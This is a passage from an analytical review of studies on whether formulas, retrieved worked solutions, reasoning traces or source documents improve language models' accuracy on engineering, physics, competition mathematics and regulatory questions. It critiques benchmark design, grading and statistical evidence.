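The next table gives the average accuracy of the 16 models.

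| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 66.6% |
| Reworded | 81.5% | 61.6% |
| Reworded, with knowledge | 85.5% | 68.6% |
| Mathematics only | 89.4% | 79.2% |

Compared with the reworded version, the added knowledge raised accuracy by 4.0 points on level 1 problems and 7.0 points on the harder level 2 problems. But it removed a slightly smaller share of the wrong answers at level 2 (18%) than at level 1 (22%).

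Removing the engineering context raised accuracy by another 3.9 points at level 1 and 10.6 at level 2. So for multi-step problems, setting up the calculation seems to be a bigger obstacle than missing knowledge. A worked solution to a similar problem might help more with this step because it shows how to do it.

The mathematical version tests more than arithmetic, and it can make a problem much easier. In the platform example, the whole set-up is done and only one division remains. In a chemistry example, it includes the instruction to take the smaller of two quantities, which is the main idea of the problem. The 10.6 points therefore measure how much it helps to have someone else choose the formula, pick the values and arrange the steps.

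The versions with and without added knowledge are easier to compare because the question stays the same. But the added text includes conversions and assumptions as well as formulas, so it helps more than a formula sheet would. As in the earlier supplied-formula tests, the model doesn't have to search for this information.

### Which models gained

Weak models gained the most from the added knowledge. At level 2, Qwen2.5-7B solved 37% of the reworded problems, 54% with the added knowledge and 69% in the mathematical version. GPT-4.1 Nano gained 15 points from the added knowledge, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the strongest models, gained about 2, and DeepSeek-V3 also improved very little. The one-page formula sheet in the heat-shield test also helped the weaker of two models more.

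Added knowledge helped most in chemical and biological engineering and least in systems and control. Zhou and colleagues suggest that chemical problems depend more on knowing formulas, while control problems need longer chains of reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues interpret the drop from the original to the reworded problems (5.0 points at level 2) as a sign that models rely on familiar patterns. But their rewording instructions also included making the answer "as difficult as possible", so some of the reworded problems may be harder. This doesn't affect the gain from added knowledge, which is measured against the reworded problems.

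Zhou and colleagues did not make a version of the level 3 problems with added knowledge, because these problems are too open-ended. Experts averaged about 8.6 out of 10 on them, and the best models scored about 7. The models did worst at applying specialist knowledge and handling uncertainty. Supplying a formula might help them apply specialist knowledge, but the benchmark can't measure by how much.

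### Why the gain can grow and then shrink

The two studies' results on difficulty seem to conflict, but a simple calculation shows how the same help can produce both. The first section used a model that gets the formula right 60% of the time, and the values and the arithmetic each right 90% of the time. The next table shows how much a perfect formula at every step would help that model as problems get longer, if all the steps fail independently.

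| Formulas needed | Right from memory | Right with perfect formulas | Gain in points | Wrong answers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 81% | 32 | 63% |
| 3 | 11% | 53% | 42 | 47% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 12% | 12 | 12% |

As problems get longer, the gain in points from supplying formulas first rises, because the model has more chances to use a wrong formula. It then falls, because the model is increasingly likely to make some other mistake. The share of wrong answers removed falls throughout.

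This fits much of what the studies found. Average gains in points rose from level 1 to level 2 in EngiBench, where most models could do most of the problems. On the harder physics sets, gains fell for the two smallest models, which were already doing poorly. Supplied knowledge removed a smaller share of wrong answers on the harder problems in both studies, except for Phi, one of the four small models. The calculation doesn't prove this is the cause, since harder problems also differ in other ways, such as needing less familiar formulas. But it shows that a smaller gain in points on hard problems doesn't have to mean the formulas were less relevant.

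### Newer models with an open book

The models tested in EngiBench are more than a year old. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) reports results for newer models, most of them from 2026, on 150 types of engineering problem. A program generates each problem with new numbers and calculates every intermediate value, so the correct answer doesn't depend on a human solution or a model judge.

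Gull and colleagues tested 405 of the problems with the governing equations in the prompt but without data tables or constants. Partly correct answers get half credit on this benchmark.

| Model | Score on the full benchmark, no equations | Change when given equations |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8 | +6.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, without reasoning | 85.2 | less than 5 either way |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7 | less than 5 either way |

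Only gpt-oss-20b, the weakest of the three models, clearly benefited, and part of its gain came from running out of space less often before finishing. On the problems it answered both times, it gained 4.4 points.

GPT-5.4 mini is the more informative case because it had about 15 points left to gain. Supplying the equations raised its score little or not at all, but letting it reason before answering raised its score on the full benchmark by 11.8 points, to 96.9. Apparently it could already produce most of the equations but made mistakes when using them.

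Experts read 137 wrong answers from four models and found that calculation errors were the most common type for every model. gpt-oss-20b made the most conceptual errors and was the only model in which the experts found invented values or equations. Conceptual errors were rarer on easy problems than on harder ones, so supplying formulas may correct more errors on harder problems. Gull and colleagues don't report the open-book gains by difficulty.

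Models still got longer problems wrong more often. Across the 11 models in the main test, each additional intermediate value that a solution required raised the odds of a wrong answer by about 21%. But the five best models scored 94–98 even on the most advanced problems, so perfect formulas could raise their scores on those problems by at most 6 points.

### How much room is left on hard physics

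EngTrace's problems resemble exam questions, but scores on several research-level physics benchmarks still look low. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to check whether the low scores were caused by the models or the benchmarks. The next table gives their results for GPT-5.6-Sol. The last column shows how many questions the model got right at least once in four attempts after the corrections.

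| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Right at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 26.5% | 90.2% | 95.4% |
| PRISM-Physics | 13.0% | 94.6% | 96.0% |
| UGPhysics | 83.0% | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 91.4% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 98.0% |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 94.4% |

On the first four benchmarks, the physicists reviewed 250 questions that the original graders had marked wrong and found that only 12 were the model's own mistakes. In one of the others, GPT-5.6-Sol gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), where P is the weight of a ball. The reference answer, √6P/18, is equal to this, but PHYBench's automatic grader scored the model's answer zero. In another, the reference solution had the right algebra until the last line, which mistakenly turned 2 − √2 into −√2.

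The corrected score for HLE-Physics is probably too high as a measure of the whole benchmark. The physicists looked for faulty questions only among the 98 that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and removed 86 of them. Of the 116 questions that remained, the model had solved 104 at least once in an earlier run. PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics have the same bias to a lesser degree.

CMT-Benchmark and CritPt give stronger evidence because experts reviewed every question they selected, whether or not the model had failed it, and repaired most of the faulty ones. On the 56 CritPt questions they covered, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% with the original wording when graded against the experts' own solutions. The published score is 32.3%, and most of the difference seems to come from the grading. However, the published score covers 70 questions, and a few of the experts' solutions may share a model's mistakes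 because the experts could use AI tools when writing them.

The last column helps show how much missing knowledge could matter, since errors caused by missing knowledge recur across attempts more than slips do. On the three benchmarks written by experts, GPT-5.6-Sol failed all four attempts on only 2–9% of the corrected questions. It had tools on these benchmarks, so looking things up may already have raised its scores. A better formula collection would probably add little for a model this strong.

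Smaller models have more room to improve. Without tools, Qwen3.8-27B scored between 28% and 55% on the same three corrected benchmarks. Ansari and colleagues didn't test whether supplying formulas would raise its scores.

### A correct minus sign in the wrong calculation

Ansari and colleagues also examined 45 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol failed in at least three of four attempts, even after the corrections. A perfect formula sheet would not have prevented many of these failures. In one problem, the model correctly found three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, but the model added 1/48, 1/16 and 1/128.

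In another problem, a projectile explodes in flight and the model has to reason about where the fragments land. All four attempts applied the rule for the motion of the centre of mass to the landing positions. The rule is correct, but it relates the fragments' positions at a single moment, and these fragments can land at different times. The formula sheet in the small-model study gives the centre-of-mass equation without this restriction.

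The example that bears most clearly on retrieval is a calculation in theoretical physics. In three of the four attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol included an extra minus sign taken from a published paper. The sign was right for the related quantity that the paper calculated, but wrong for the quantity in the question. Ansari and colleagues don't say whether the model looked the paper up or remembered it.

A retriever could easily cause the same error, since a paper on a closely related quantity uses nearly the same words and symbols as the question. Checking the answer against the paper wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the model would have copied the sign accurately. Preventing the error would require a retrieved entry that states exactly which quantity the equation gives and which sign convention it uses, and a model that compares both with the question.

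## Competition problems with retrieved worked solutions

A formula sheet, like the one the small physics models used, lists relations but doesn't show how to choose among them or what order to apply them in. A worked solution to a similar problem shows both. Competition mathematics is a good place to test whether worked solutions help, because decades of contests have produced large collections of solved problems.

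*ThinkRetrieve* (Singh, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a useful match. The test problem is to find d, given that (sin x)⁷ equals a sin 7x + b sin 5x + c sin 3x + d sin x for some constants. One problem in the collection is to find the same kind of constants for sin³ θ. The answers differ, since the coefficient of sin θ is 3/4 and d is 35/64, but both problems can be solved by writing the sine in terms of complex exponentials, multiplying out the power and collecting the terms.

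A worked solution contains another problem's numbers where a formula would have variables. The model has to separate the method from those numbers, and the retriever has to find a problem that uses the same method, not just similar wording.

### Searching once or searching on demand

Shakya, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval helps Reasoning in LLMs*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, which has 1,319 school-level word problems, and MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems at five levels of difficulty. The knowledge bases were a broad collection of mathematical text and a set of questions with answers.

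With static retrieval, the software searched once, using the problem itself as the query, and put the best results in the prompt. With adaptive retrieval, the model could write a search request in the middle of its solution. The software then paused the model, ran the search, inserted the result and let the model continue.

| Condition | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 43.7% | 29.8% |
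| Chain-of-thought | 82.1% | 44.2% |
| Static retrieval | 75.8% | 42.4% |
| Adaptive retrieval | 83.2% | 50.6% |

Static retrieval did worse than no retrieval on both benchmarks. The loss was larger on GSM8K, whose problems need little more than careful reading and arithmetic, so there was almost nothing useful to look up.

The two kinds of retrieval differed in content and instructions as well as timing. In the adaptive condition, a further prompt could reduce the search results to one sentence stating a general method without numbers, and Shakya and colleagues report that this format worked best. The model was also told never to copy numbers from what it found, a rule missing from the static prompt. The best form of adaptive retrieval therefore gave the model something closer to a formula than to a worked solution.

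The next table gives the MATH-500 results by difficulty.

| Level | Chain-of-thought | Static retrieval | Adaptive retrieval | Problems with a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 72.1% | 76.7% | 86.0% | 14.0% |
| 2 | 60.0% | 63.3% | 67.8% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 52.4% | 49.5% | 61.9% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 38.3% | 32.0% | 47.7% | 41.4% |
| 5 (hardest) | 23.9% | 21.6% | 21.6% | 60.4% |

The model searched more often as problems got harder, reaching 60% of the problems at level 5, but it got three fewer right at that level than with chain-of-thought. Its largest gain in percentage points was at level 1, where it hardly searched.

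### A gain without any retrieved text

Shakya and colleagues also report, for each problem, whether the model searched and whether it was right under each condition. In the next table, "gained" is the number of problems the model got right only with adaptive retrieval, and "lost" is the number it got right only with chain-of-thought.

| | Problems | Right with chain-of-thought | Right with adaptive retrieval | Gained | Lost | Net |
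|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, search made | 194 | 57 | 57 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| MATH-500, no search | 306 | 164 | 195 | 54 | 23 | +31 |
| GSM8K, search made | 92 | 73 | 65 | 6 | 14 | −8 |
| GSM8K, no search | 1,227 | 1,010 | 1,033 | 100 | 77 | +23 |

On MATH-500, the whole net gain came from problems on which the model retrieved nothing. (The published counts give a net gain of 31 problems, one fewer than the overall accuracies imply.) On GSM8K, the problems on which the model searched lowered the total.

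On the 306 problems where the model chose not to search, it got 63.7% right, about 10 points more than chain-of-thought, which got 164 right, or 53.6%. Shakya and colleagues report a gap of 19.5 points, which overstates the difference because it uses chain-of-thought's score of 44.2% on all 500 problems, including the hard ones on which the model did search.

They interpret the result as a sign that the model can detect gaps in its knowledge. The MATH-500 results give this some support. Chain-of-thought solved only 29% of the problems on which the model later searched, compared with the 38% expected from their spread over the five difficulty levels, so the model tended to search on problems that were hard for it in particular. The evidence from GSM8K is much weaker, since chain-of-thought solved 79% of the problems with a search and 82% of the others.

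However, recognizing which problems are hard doesn't by itself produce more right answers on the rest. The most obvious explanation for the improvement on the 306 problems without a search is the prompt. The adaptive prompt says the model can look up any formula or definition it needs, which may make it check its assumptions more carefully. In one GSM8K problem, a buyer wants 16 glasses that cost $5 each, but every second glass costs 60% of that price. With the ordinary prompt, the model applied the discount to every glass after the first and answered $50. With the adaptive prompt, it priced the glasses in pairs and got the correct answer, $64, without searching.

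Formatting and length limits could also explain the result. The chain-of-thought prompt requires exactly one tagged answer with nothing after it, while the adaptive prompt is less strict, so formatting errors may have invalidated different numbers of answers under the two prompts. Solutions were also limited to 1,024 tokens (word fragments), so a prompt that led to shorter solutions would have had fewer of them cut off. Shakya and colleagues don't report how often either problem occurred.

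Chance is an unlikely explanation for the MATH-500 result. If the change of prompt made no difference on average, a split as uneven as 54 to 23 would occur less than once in a thousand tests, and one as uneven as the 100 to 77 on GSM8K would occur about once in ten. The study doesn't include a run with the adaptive prompt and a search tool that always returns nothing, which would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the retrieved text.

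Retrieved text still mattered in some of the 25 gains and 25 losses. In one problem, the model had to factor x⁸ + 3x⁴ − 4 and add the values of the factors at x = 1. With chain-of-thought, it assumed that x⁴ + 4 can't be factored and answered 9. With adaptive retrieval, it looked up that step and found x⁴ + 4 = (x² + 2x + 2)(x² − 2x + 2), which led to the correct answer of 10. In another problem, a saleswoman sells a third of her vacuum cleaners, then two more, then half of what is left, and has five at the end. With chain-of-thought, the model correctly found that she started with 18. With adaptive retrieval, a search in the middle of the solution returned a general rule that didn't fit, and the model answered 12.

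### Inserting a similar example during reasoning

ThinkRetrieve searches automatically instead of letting the model decide when to search. The model reasons until it reaches a tentative answer. The software combines that answer with the question, finds the most similar solved problem among about 310,000, and inserts it into the model's reasoning with a prompt to check again. This repeats until the model reaches its token limit.

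Singh and colleagues compared this with four alternatives, using five small models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) trained to reason at length. AIME 2025 is a set of 30 problems from a difficult American competition. The next table shows the average published scores across the five models.

| Condition | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reasoning | 91.7% | 90.7% | 37.5% |
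| Prompted to keep thinking | 91.0% | 91.4% | 42.0% |
| Three similar examples at the start | 91.2% | 90.3% | 37.8% |
| Random examples during reasoning | 91.4% | 91.0% | 42.9% |
| Similar examples during reasoning | 93.3% | 92.6% | 47.6% |

Giving the model similar examples at the start made almost no difference, which agrees with the poor results for static retrieval on Llama. On AIME, inserting random examples during reasoning helped about as much as prompting the model to keep thinking, so part of the benefit comes from making the model go over its work again. Similar examples added about 5 points more, which does seem to come from their content.

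Singh and colleagues removed near-copies of the test problems from the collection. They then repeated part of the experiment with a filter that blocked every example with the same final answer as the test problem. Accuracy didn't fall, so the models weren't simply copying answers from the retrieved solutions.

The largest gains were on AIME 2025, the hardest benchmark, which is the opposite of what happened with Llama at level 5. This is probably partly because the reasoning models already solved over 90% of MATH-500, so only AIME left much room to improve. They were also much stronger than Llama and may have been better at adapting a method to a new problem. But AIME 2025 is small, and each score is the best from several token limits, selected after the test results were known.

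Singh and colleagues also report a net gain of 28 points on level 5 of MATH-500 for one model, Qwen3-4B, at one token allowance. In this analysis, prompting the model to keep thinking failed on at least 15.5% of problems at every allowance, which is hard to reconcile with its best score of 93.7% in the main results. The analysis probably used a harder sample, so the 28 points shouldn't be taken as the gain on the whole benchmark.

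If a retrieved problem looks like the one being solved but its solution differs at an important step, the example can lead the model to the same wrong answer in every attempt, and a majority vote would then select that answer.

### Near misses

*MathNet* (Wen, Zainal and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a search can distinguish a useful problem from one that resembles the question but needs different mathematics. For example, x² + y² = 1 and √(a² + b²) = 1 describe the same circle, but an ordinary retriever will often rank the straight line x + y = 1 as a closer match to x² + y² = 1 because they share more symbols.

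The retrieval test uses 15,000 olympiad problems. For each problem, a language model wrote near misses and equivalent versions that range from lightly reworded to heavily disguised. One original asks for every whole number n such that, for each divisor d of n, the number d + 1 is either prime or another divisor of n. The disguised version is about a theatre manager arranging n seats in rows. The near miss keeps nearly all the original wording but changes the conditions on the divisors.

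The best of seven embedding models ranked the intended version first only 6% of the time. That figure understates how well the search works, because even a perfect retriever would average 33%. The collection contains three equivalent versions of each problem, and each test counts only one as correct. The results for disguised problems are more informative. A Google embedding model did best on them, finding the disguised version among its top five results 9% of the time and among its top ten 54% of the time.

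To measure the effect on answers, Wen and colleagues had experts pair 35 olympiad problems with 35 others that need a similar idea. In one pair, the target problem is to prove that a product of 2,014 consecutive whole numbers cannot equal a product of 4,028 under certain conditions. The other problem is to prove that two people get different results when one multiplies a billion consecutive numbers and the other multiplies two million. The two problems share few words but need the same kind of argument.

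Each model attempted the 35 target problems without help, then with a problem and solution found by embedding search, then with a problem and solution chosen by the expert. Human experts and model judges graded the answers separately.

| Model | Humans: alone | Humans: search | Humans: expert's choice | Judges: alone | Judges: search | Judges: expert's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 84.8 | 89.5 | 97.3 | 82.2 | 87.9 | 89.0 |
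| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.1 | 92.9 | 87.5 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 75.2 | 86.6 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 85.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.4 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 73.1 | 67.7 | 69.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 55.5 | 52.4 | 46.0 | 50.3 | 56.4 |
| Olmo 3 Think | 45.2 | 54.6 | 47.6 | 49.5 | 45.6 | 51.1 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus | 15.1 | 14.3 | 16.7 | 24.1 | 19.6 | 30.0 |
| Average | 61.9 | 66.5 | 67.3 | 62.2 | 60.5 | 65.4 |

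GPT-5 seems to show the expected pattern only under human grading. The human graders found that the search result didn't help it, while the expert's choice raised its score from 76.8% to 86.6%. The model judges recorded a small drop with the expert's choice, from 87.1% to 85.8%. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly worse with the expert's choice than alone according to the human graders, and slightly better according to the model judges.

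The test is too small to show whether such differences are real. GPT-5's gain of 9.8 points amounts to about three and a half problems. The published standard errors are 7.1 and 5.8 points, which gives a standard error of about 9 points for the difference if the two scores are independent. Both conditions used the same problems, so a problem-by-problem comparison might be more precise, but the study doesn't include one. DeepSeek's gain of 12.5 points is the strongest result, at nearly two standard errors.

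Gemini 3 Pro's score without an example differed by 16 points between the human graders and the judges, more than any example changed any model's score. Wen and colleagues conclude that retrieval helps most when the example truly shares the problem's structure. The judges' marks support this conclusion, since all seven models scored higher with the expert's example than with the one found by search. Under human grading, only three did, and the average scores with the two examples were less than a point apart.

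### Past papers for the physics olympiad

In *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Olympic-Level Physics Problem Solving*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models old competition questions with solutions, similar to the past papers students often practise on. Their benchmark, PhoPile, has 390 physics olympiad questions from 2019–2021 and a knowledge base of 2,662 older ones with solutions. For each question, a retriever added two old questions and their solutions to the prompt.

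The next table gives the share of text-only questions whose answers earned full marks. BM25 is a keyword search, and the other three retrievers use embeddings.

| Model | No retrieval | MiniLM | BM25 | Dragon+ | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 26.4% | 24.1% | 25.2% | 25.7% | 25.2% |
| Gemini Pro | 17.2% | 16.2% | 15.9% | 16.4% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5% | 5.4% | 19.1% | 13.6% | 10.3% |
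| GPT-3.5 | 8.0% | 8.7% | 8.2% | 10.0% | 7.7% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.1% |

Retrieval lowered the score in 14 of the 20 comparisons. GPT-4, the strongest of these now old models, did slightly worse with every retriever. Gemini Pro with Contriever had the most impressive gain, but also the most doubtful. Its share of full marks rose from 17% to 31%, while its average mark fell slightly, from 5.30 to 5.19 out of 10. No other retriever helped Gemini Pro, so an error in the run or the grading is at least as likely as a real improvement.

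GPT-4 graded the answers, and it often disagreed with human graders. Its mark matched the average mark of three olympiad instructors 37% of the time and came within two points of it 73% of the time. Exact agreement is a strict test because an average of three marks is often not a whole number, but a gap of more than two points on over a quarter of the answers is still large. Disagreement matters more here because an answer passes only if GPT-4 gives it exactly 10.

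The PhoPile study by Zheng and colleagues identifies three ways that retrieving old questions harmed models' answers. The retrievers picked questions with similar wording instead of ones that used the same law. Some of the old solutions only outlined an approach, and the models copied that style and never reached a final answer. Models also used conditions from an old question as if the new one had stated them, despite instructions in the prompt not to. This last problem is a value error caused by retrieval itself. Retrieving a bare formula carries much less risk of it because the formula has no values for the model to copy.

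The researchers tried to limit the harm from retrieval by having GPT-4 choose the better of two answers, one written with retrieval and one without. This raised GPT-4's own score to between 27.0% and 28.5%, depending on the retriever. But this method also gave the model two attempts at each question, and choosing between two answers written without retrieval might have helped just as much.

### Retrieving the reasoning instead of the solution

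A reasoning trace, the record of what a model wrote while working on a problem, includes the wrong turns that a published solution leaves out, along with the checks that exposed them. In *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks*, Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a knowledge base from an older Gemini model's traces on 59,000 problems, mostly mathematical. They used static retrieval and put the three best matches in the prompt. The next table gives results on the 60 AIME problems from 2025 and 2026.

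| Material in the prompt | GPT-5 | GPT-OSS-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.3% | 53.3% |
| Random passages | 86.7% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| Web pages on mathematics | 85.0% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Files from GitHub, a site for program code | 91.7% | 76.7% | 60.0% |
| Finished answers to similar problems | 81.7% | 83.3% | 68.3% |
| Extracts from reasoning traces | 91.7% | 85.0% | 80.0% |
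| Traces rewritten as mistakes to avoid | 93.3% | 81.7% | 76.7% |

All three models scored higher with traces than with finished answers, though for GPT-OSS-120B the difference was one problem. Ordinary web pages on mathematics lowered every score. So static retrieval can help with competition problems, but the benefit seems to depend heavily on what the knowledge base contains.

GPT-5's gain from the trace extracts is weaker evidence than it looks. The gain is only three problems out of 60, and passages from GitHub, which are unlikely to help much with competition mathematics, produced the same gain. Arabzadeh and colleagues describe the AIME scores as averages over eight attempts, which should reduce the effect of luck. But every score in the table is a whole number of problems out of 60, which would be very unlikely if the scores were averages.

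Gemini 2.5 Flash's 27-point gain is too large to dismiss as luck, but better reasoning may not account for all of it. Answers were limited to about 16,000 tokens, and in the one case the study describes in detail, all eight attempts without retrieval stopped mid-sentence before reaching an answer. With retrieved advice, seven of eight succeeded. The advice consisted of general warnings about set theory, such as to test assumptions on concrete examples, and the published extract doesn't mention the counting argument that solved the problem. The advice may have helped mainly by making the model finish sooner. The study doesn't report how many answers were cut off in each condition.

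Arabzadeh and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, the model from the experiment on adaptive retrieval, on the MATH benchmark. It scored 45.9% without retrieval, 48.1% with extracts from raw traces, and 53.5% with traces rewritten as procedures of at most seven steps. Raw traces lowered the scores of two other small models, but rewritten traces raised the scores of all four models tested by 7 to 14 points. This fits the earlier finding that Llama did best when the retrieved text was reduced to a general method. Some of the gain could come from overlap between the traces and the test. MATH dates from 2021, its problems have been widely copied, and a filter based on shared runs of words can miss a reworded copy.

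### Claims that a model never thinks to look up

In all of these tests, someone had already solved a similar problem. Research problems often have no such precedent, and a model may have to prove its answer instead of just stating it. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight failed proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three questions from First Proof, a set of ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research.

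The eight proofs were checked for invented references, which retrieval might prevent, and for unsupported claims. An automatic search matched 16 of the 22 references to real papers. The other six remained unresolved, but none was confirmed as invented. However, every proof depended on at least one important claim that the model neither proved nor supported with a source.

One problem is to decide whether a probability distribution from physics and a shifted copy of it are equivalent, meaning that they agree on which events have zero probability. They are not, but all three of the model's attempts reached the opposite answer. One attempt starts from the claim, described as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", that the distribution is equivalent to a simpler, well-understood one. That claim is false in three dimensions, though the rest of the proof follows correctly from it.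 In other proofs, the model applied a real theorem where its conditions don't hold, which is the same kind of formula error as using linearized theory at hypersonic speed.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee argue that retrieval would not have addressed these errors, because a model with the right papers in its prompt can still make claims without using them. They didn't test this by rerunning the questions with retrieval. The sample is also very small, only one person checked the proofs by hand, and the model is old and was never among the strongest. The First Proof mathematicians reported invented lemmas from stronger models, and retrieval seems more promising for those.

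A search can correct an unsupported assumption if the model writes a query about it. Llama 3.1 8B made a smaller mistake of the same kind when it assumed that x⁴ + 4 has no factors, and it got the right answer once it looked up that step. A search based on the question alone might not have helped, because x⁴ + 4 doesn't appear in the question. For the proof about the two distributions, the model would have had to search for the claim it had just called fundamental.

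## Numbers looked up in regulations, rulebooks and company reports

A model has to remember or look up a power limit in a treaty or a company's revenue for a given year, just as it does a fitted coefficient. In the clinical and physics tests, the documents supplied the formulas and the question supplied the values. Here the documents supply the values too, and they often contain many clauses or tables that differ only in a rule number, a frequency band or a year.

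### A multiple-choice test on radio regulations

The International Telecommunication Union's Radio Regulations, which are legally binding, limit the strength of an Earth-observation satellite's signal at the orbit of geostationary satellites to −174 dB(W/m²) in any 4 kHz band. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations*, El Kassimi, Fourati and Alouini (2025) asked GPT-4o for this limit without giving it any documents. It answered −168 and cited an article number. Decibels are logarithmic, so this 6 dB error would allow about four times the permitted power. With retrieved passages in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the right limit.

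El Kassimi and colleagues tested several models on multiple-choice questions. Flan-T5-XXL, an older language model, generated one question per passage from the regulations, with four options and an answer. A second model, trained on telecommunications text, kept only the questions it rated as good. People then removed the obviously illogical questions, but no expert checked the answers systematically.

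| Model | No documents | Documents inserted whole | Retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.6% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36% | not tested | 59% |

A much smaller DeepSeek model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained only about 3 points from retrieval.

El Kassimi and colleagues conclude from the 0.6-point gain with whole documents that a proper search is essential. But they don't explain how they fitted the documents into the 128,000 tokens that GPT-4o can read at once. If the software cut the text short, GPT-4o may never have received the relevant clause.

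### Why 97% retrieval accuracy gave 71% right answers

The best version of the retriever returned seven chunks of 700 words. It found the right text for 97% of the questions by El Kassimi and colleagues' definition, which is generous. By that definition, failed searches could explain at most 3 of the 29 points that GPT-4o lost, but a stricter definition might raise that limit.

It uses ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in two texts, with gaps allowed. A search succeeds if the retrieved text and the original passage reach 70% of the highest score possible for texts of their lengths. The lengths cancel out, which leaves a simple condition:

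longest shared series of words ≥ 0.7 × length of the shorter text

The retrieved text can run to 4,900 words, so the original passage will normally be the shorter of the two. The search then counts as successful if 70% of the passage's words appear in the right order anywhere in the retrieved text, even scattered across several clauses. This is easier in regulations because they repeat many of the same phrases. The missing 30% could also include the number that the question asks for.

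The published results suggest that the measure depends mostly on the amount of text retrieved.

| Chunks × words per chunk | Total words | Searches counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 300 | 900 | 0% |
| 7 × 150 | 1,050 | 1% |
| 5 × 300 | 1,500 | 73% |
| 7 × 300 | 2,100 | 91% |
| 3 × 700 | 2,100 | 92% |
| 5 × 500 | 2,500 | 93% |
| 7 × 500 | 3,500 | 95% |
| 5 × 700 | 3,500 | 95% |
| 7 × 700 | 4,900 | 97% |

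Settings with the same total length had almost the same retrieval score, whatever the chunk size. A higher score didn't lead to better answers. Going from three 700-word chunks to five raised the retrieval score from 92% to 95%, while the larger DeepSeek model's accuracy went from 59% to 57%, a difference well within the margin of error.

Some of the lost points may also come from faulty questions. One asks which band a certain resolution identifies for high-altitude platform stations, which are radio stations carried in the stratosphere. Without documents, GPT-4o chose 25.25–27.5 GHz, which the answer key counts as wrong. With retrieved passages, it chose the answer the key counts as correct, 27.0–27.5 GHz, but explained that the resolution identifies 25.25–27.0 GHz for signals going up and 27.0–27.5 GHz for signals coming down. Together, those two bands cover the full range of its first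 answer.

### Finding a rule by its number

*DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) tests models on the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, a competition in which students design and build a racing car. Its 1,451 questions are of six types, and many include a drawing or an image of a computer model of the car. The researchers gave GPT-4o either the whole rulebook, about 70,000 tokens, or the 12 to 15 chunks that a simple embedding search ranked highest.

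*MCERF*, a follow-up by Naghavi Khanghah, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), replaced the simple search with one that treats each page as an image, which preserves its layout, tables and figures. It also used a newer model, GPT-5 mini. In the next table, the first three rows show overlap with the reference answer, from 0 to 1, and the other three show the share of yes-or-no questions answered correctly.

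| Task | Questions | GPT-4o, whole rulebook | GPT-4o, simple search | GPT-5 mini, simple search | GPT-5 mini, page-image search | Best version of MCERF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quote the rule with a given number | 1,192 | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| List all rules on a subject | 30 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Name a highlighted part | 31 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
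| Say whether a part is visible | 62 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Check a dimension against a rule | 120 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Check performance against a rule | 16 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

The simple search failed badly at the easiest task, quoting a rule, because it matched chunks by meaning and a label such as V.3.2.4 carries almost no meaning. The page-image search raised GPT-5 mini's score from 0.14 to 0.93, and adding a keyword search raised it to 0.95. Without any retrieved text the model scored 0.05, so it hadn't memorized the rulebook.

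GPT-4o did much better with the whole rulebook than with the simple search, the opposite of the result for the radio regulations. The rulebook fits in its prompt, and the simple search often missed the rule. But supplying the whole document cost at least ten times as much, and GPT-4o still sometimes quoted a neighbouring rule, such as V.3.2.5 instead of V.3.2.4, or one with a similar number, such as F.3.2.1 instead of V.3.2.1.

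When the search missed the rule, GPT-4o often replied that the text didn't include it. LLaVA-1.5, a weaker model, made up a rule instead. *FATHOMS-RAG* (Hildebrand, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) found similar behaviour with 93 questions about research papers. Its text-only pipeline ignored tables, and models using it rarely scored above 0.23 on questions about them. The models often stated a wrong answer as fact instead of declining to answer.

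### Checking a design against a rule

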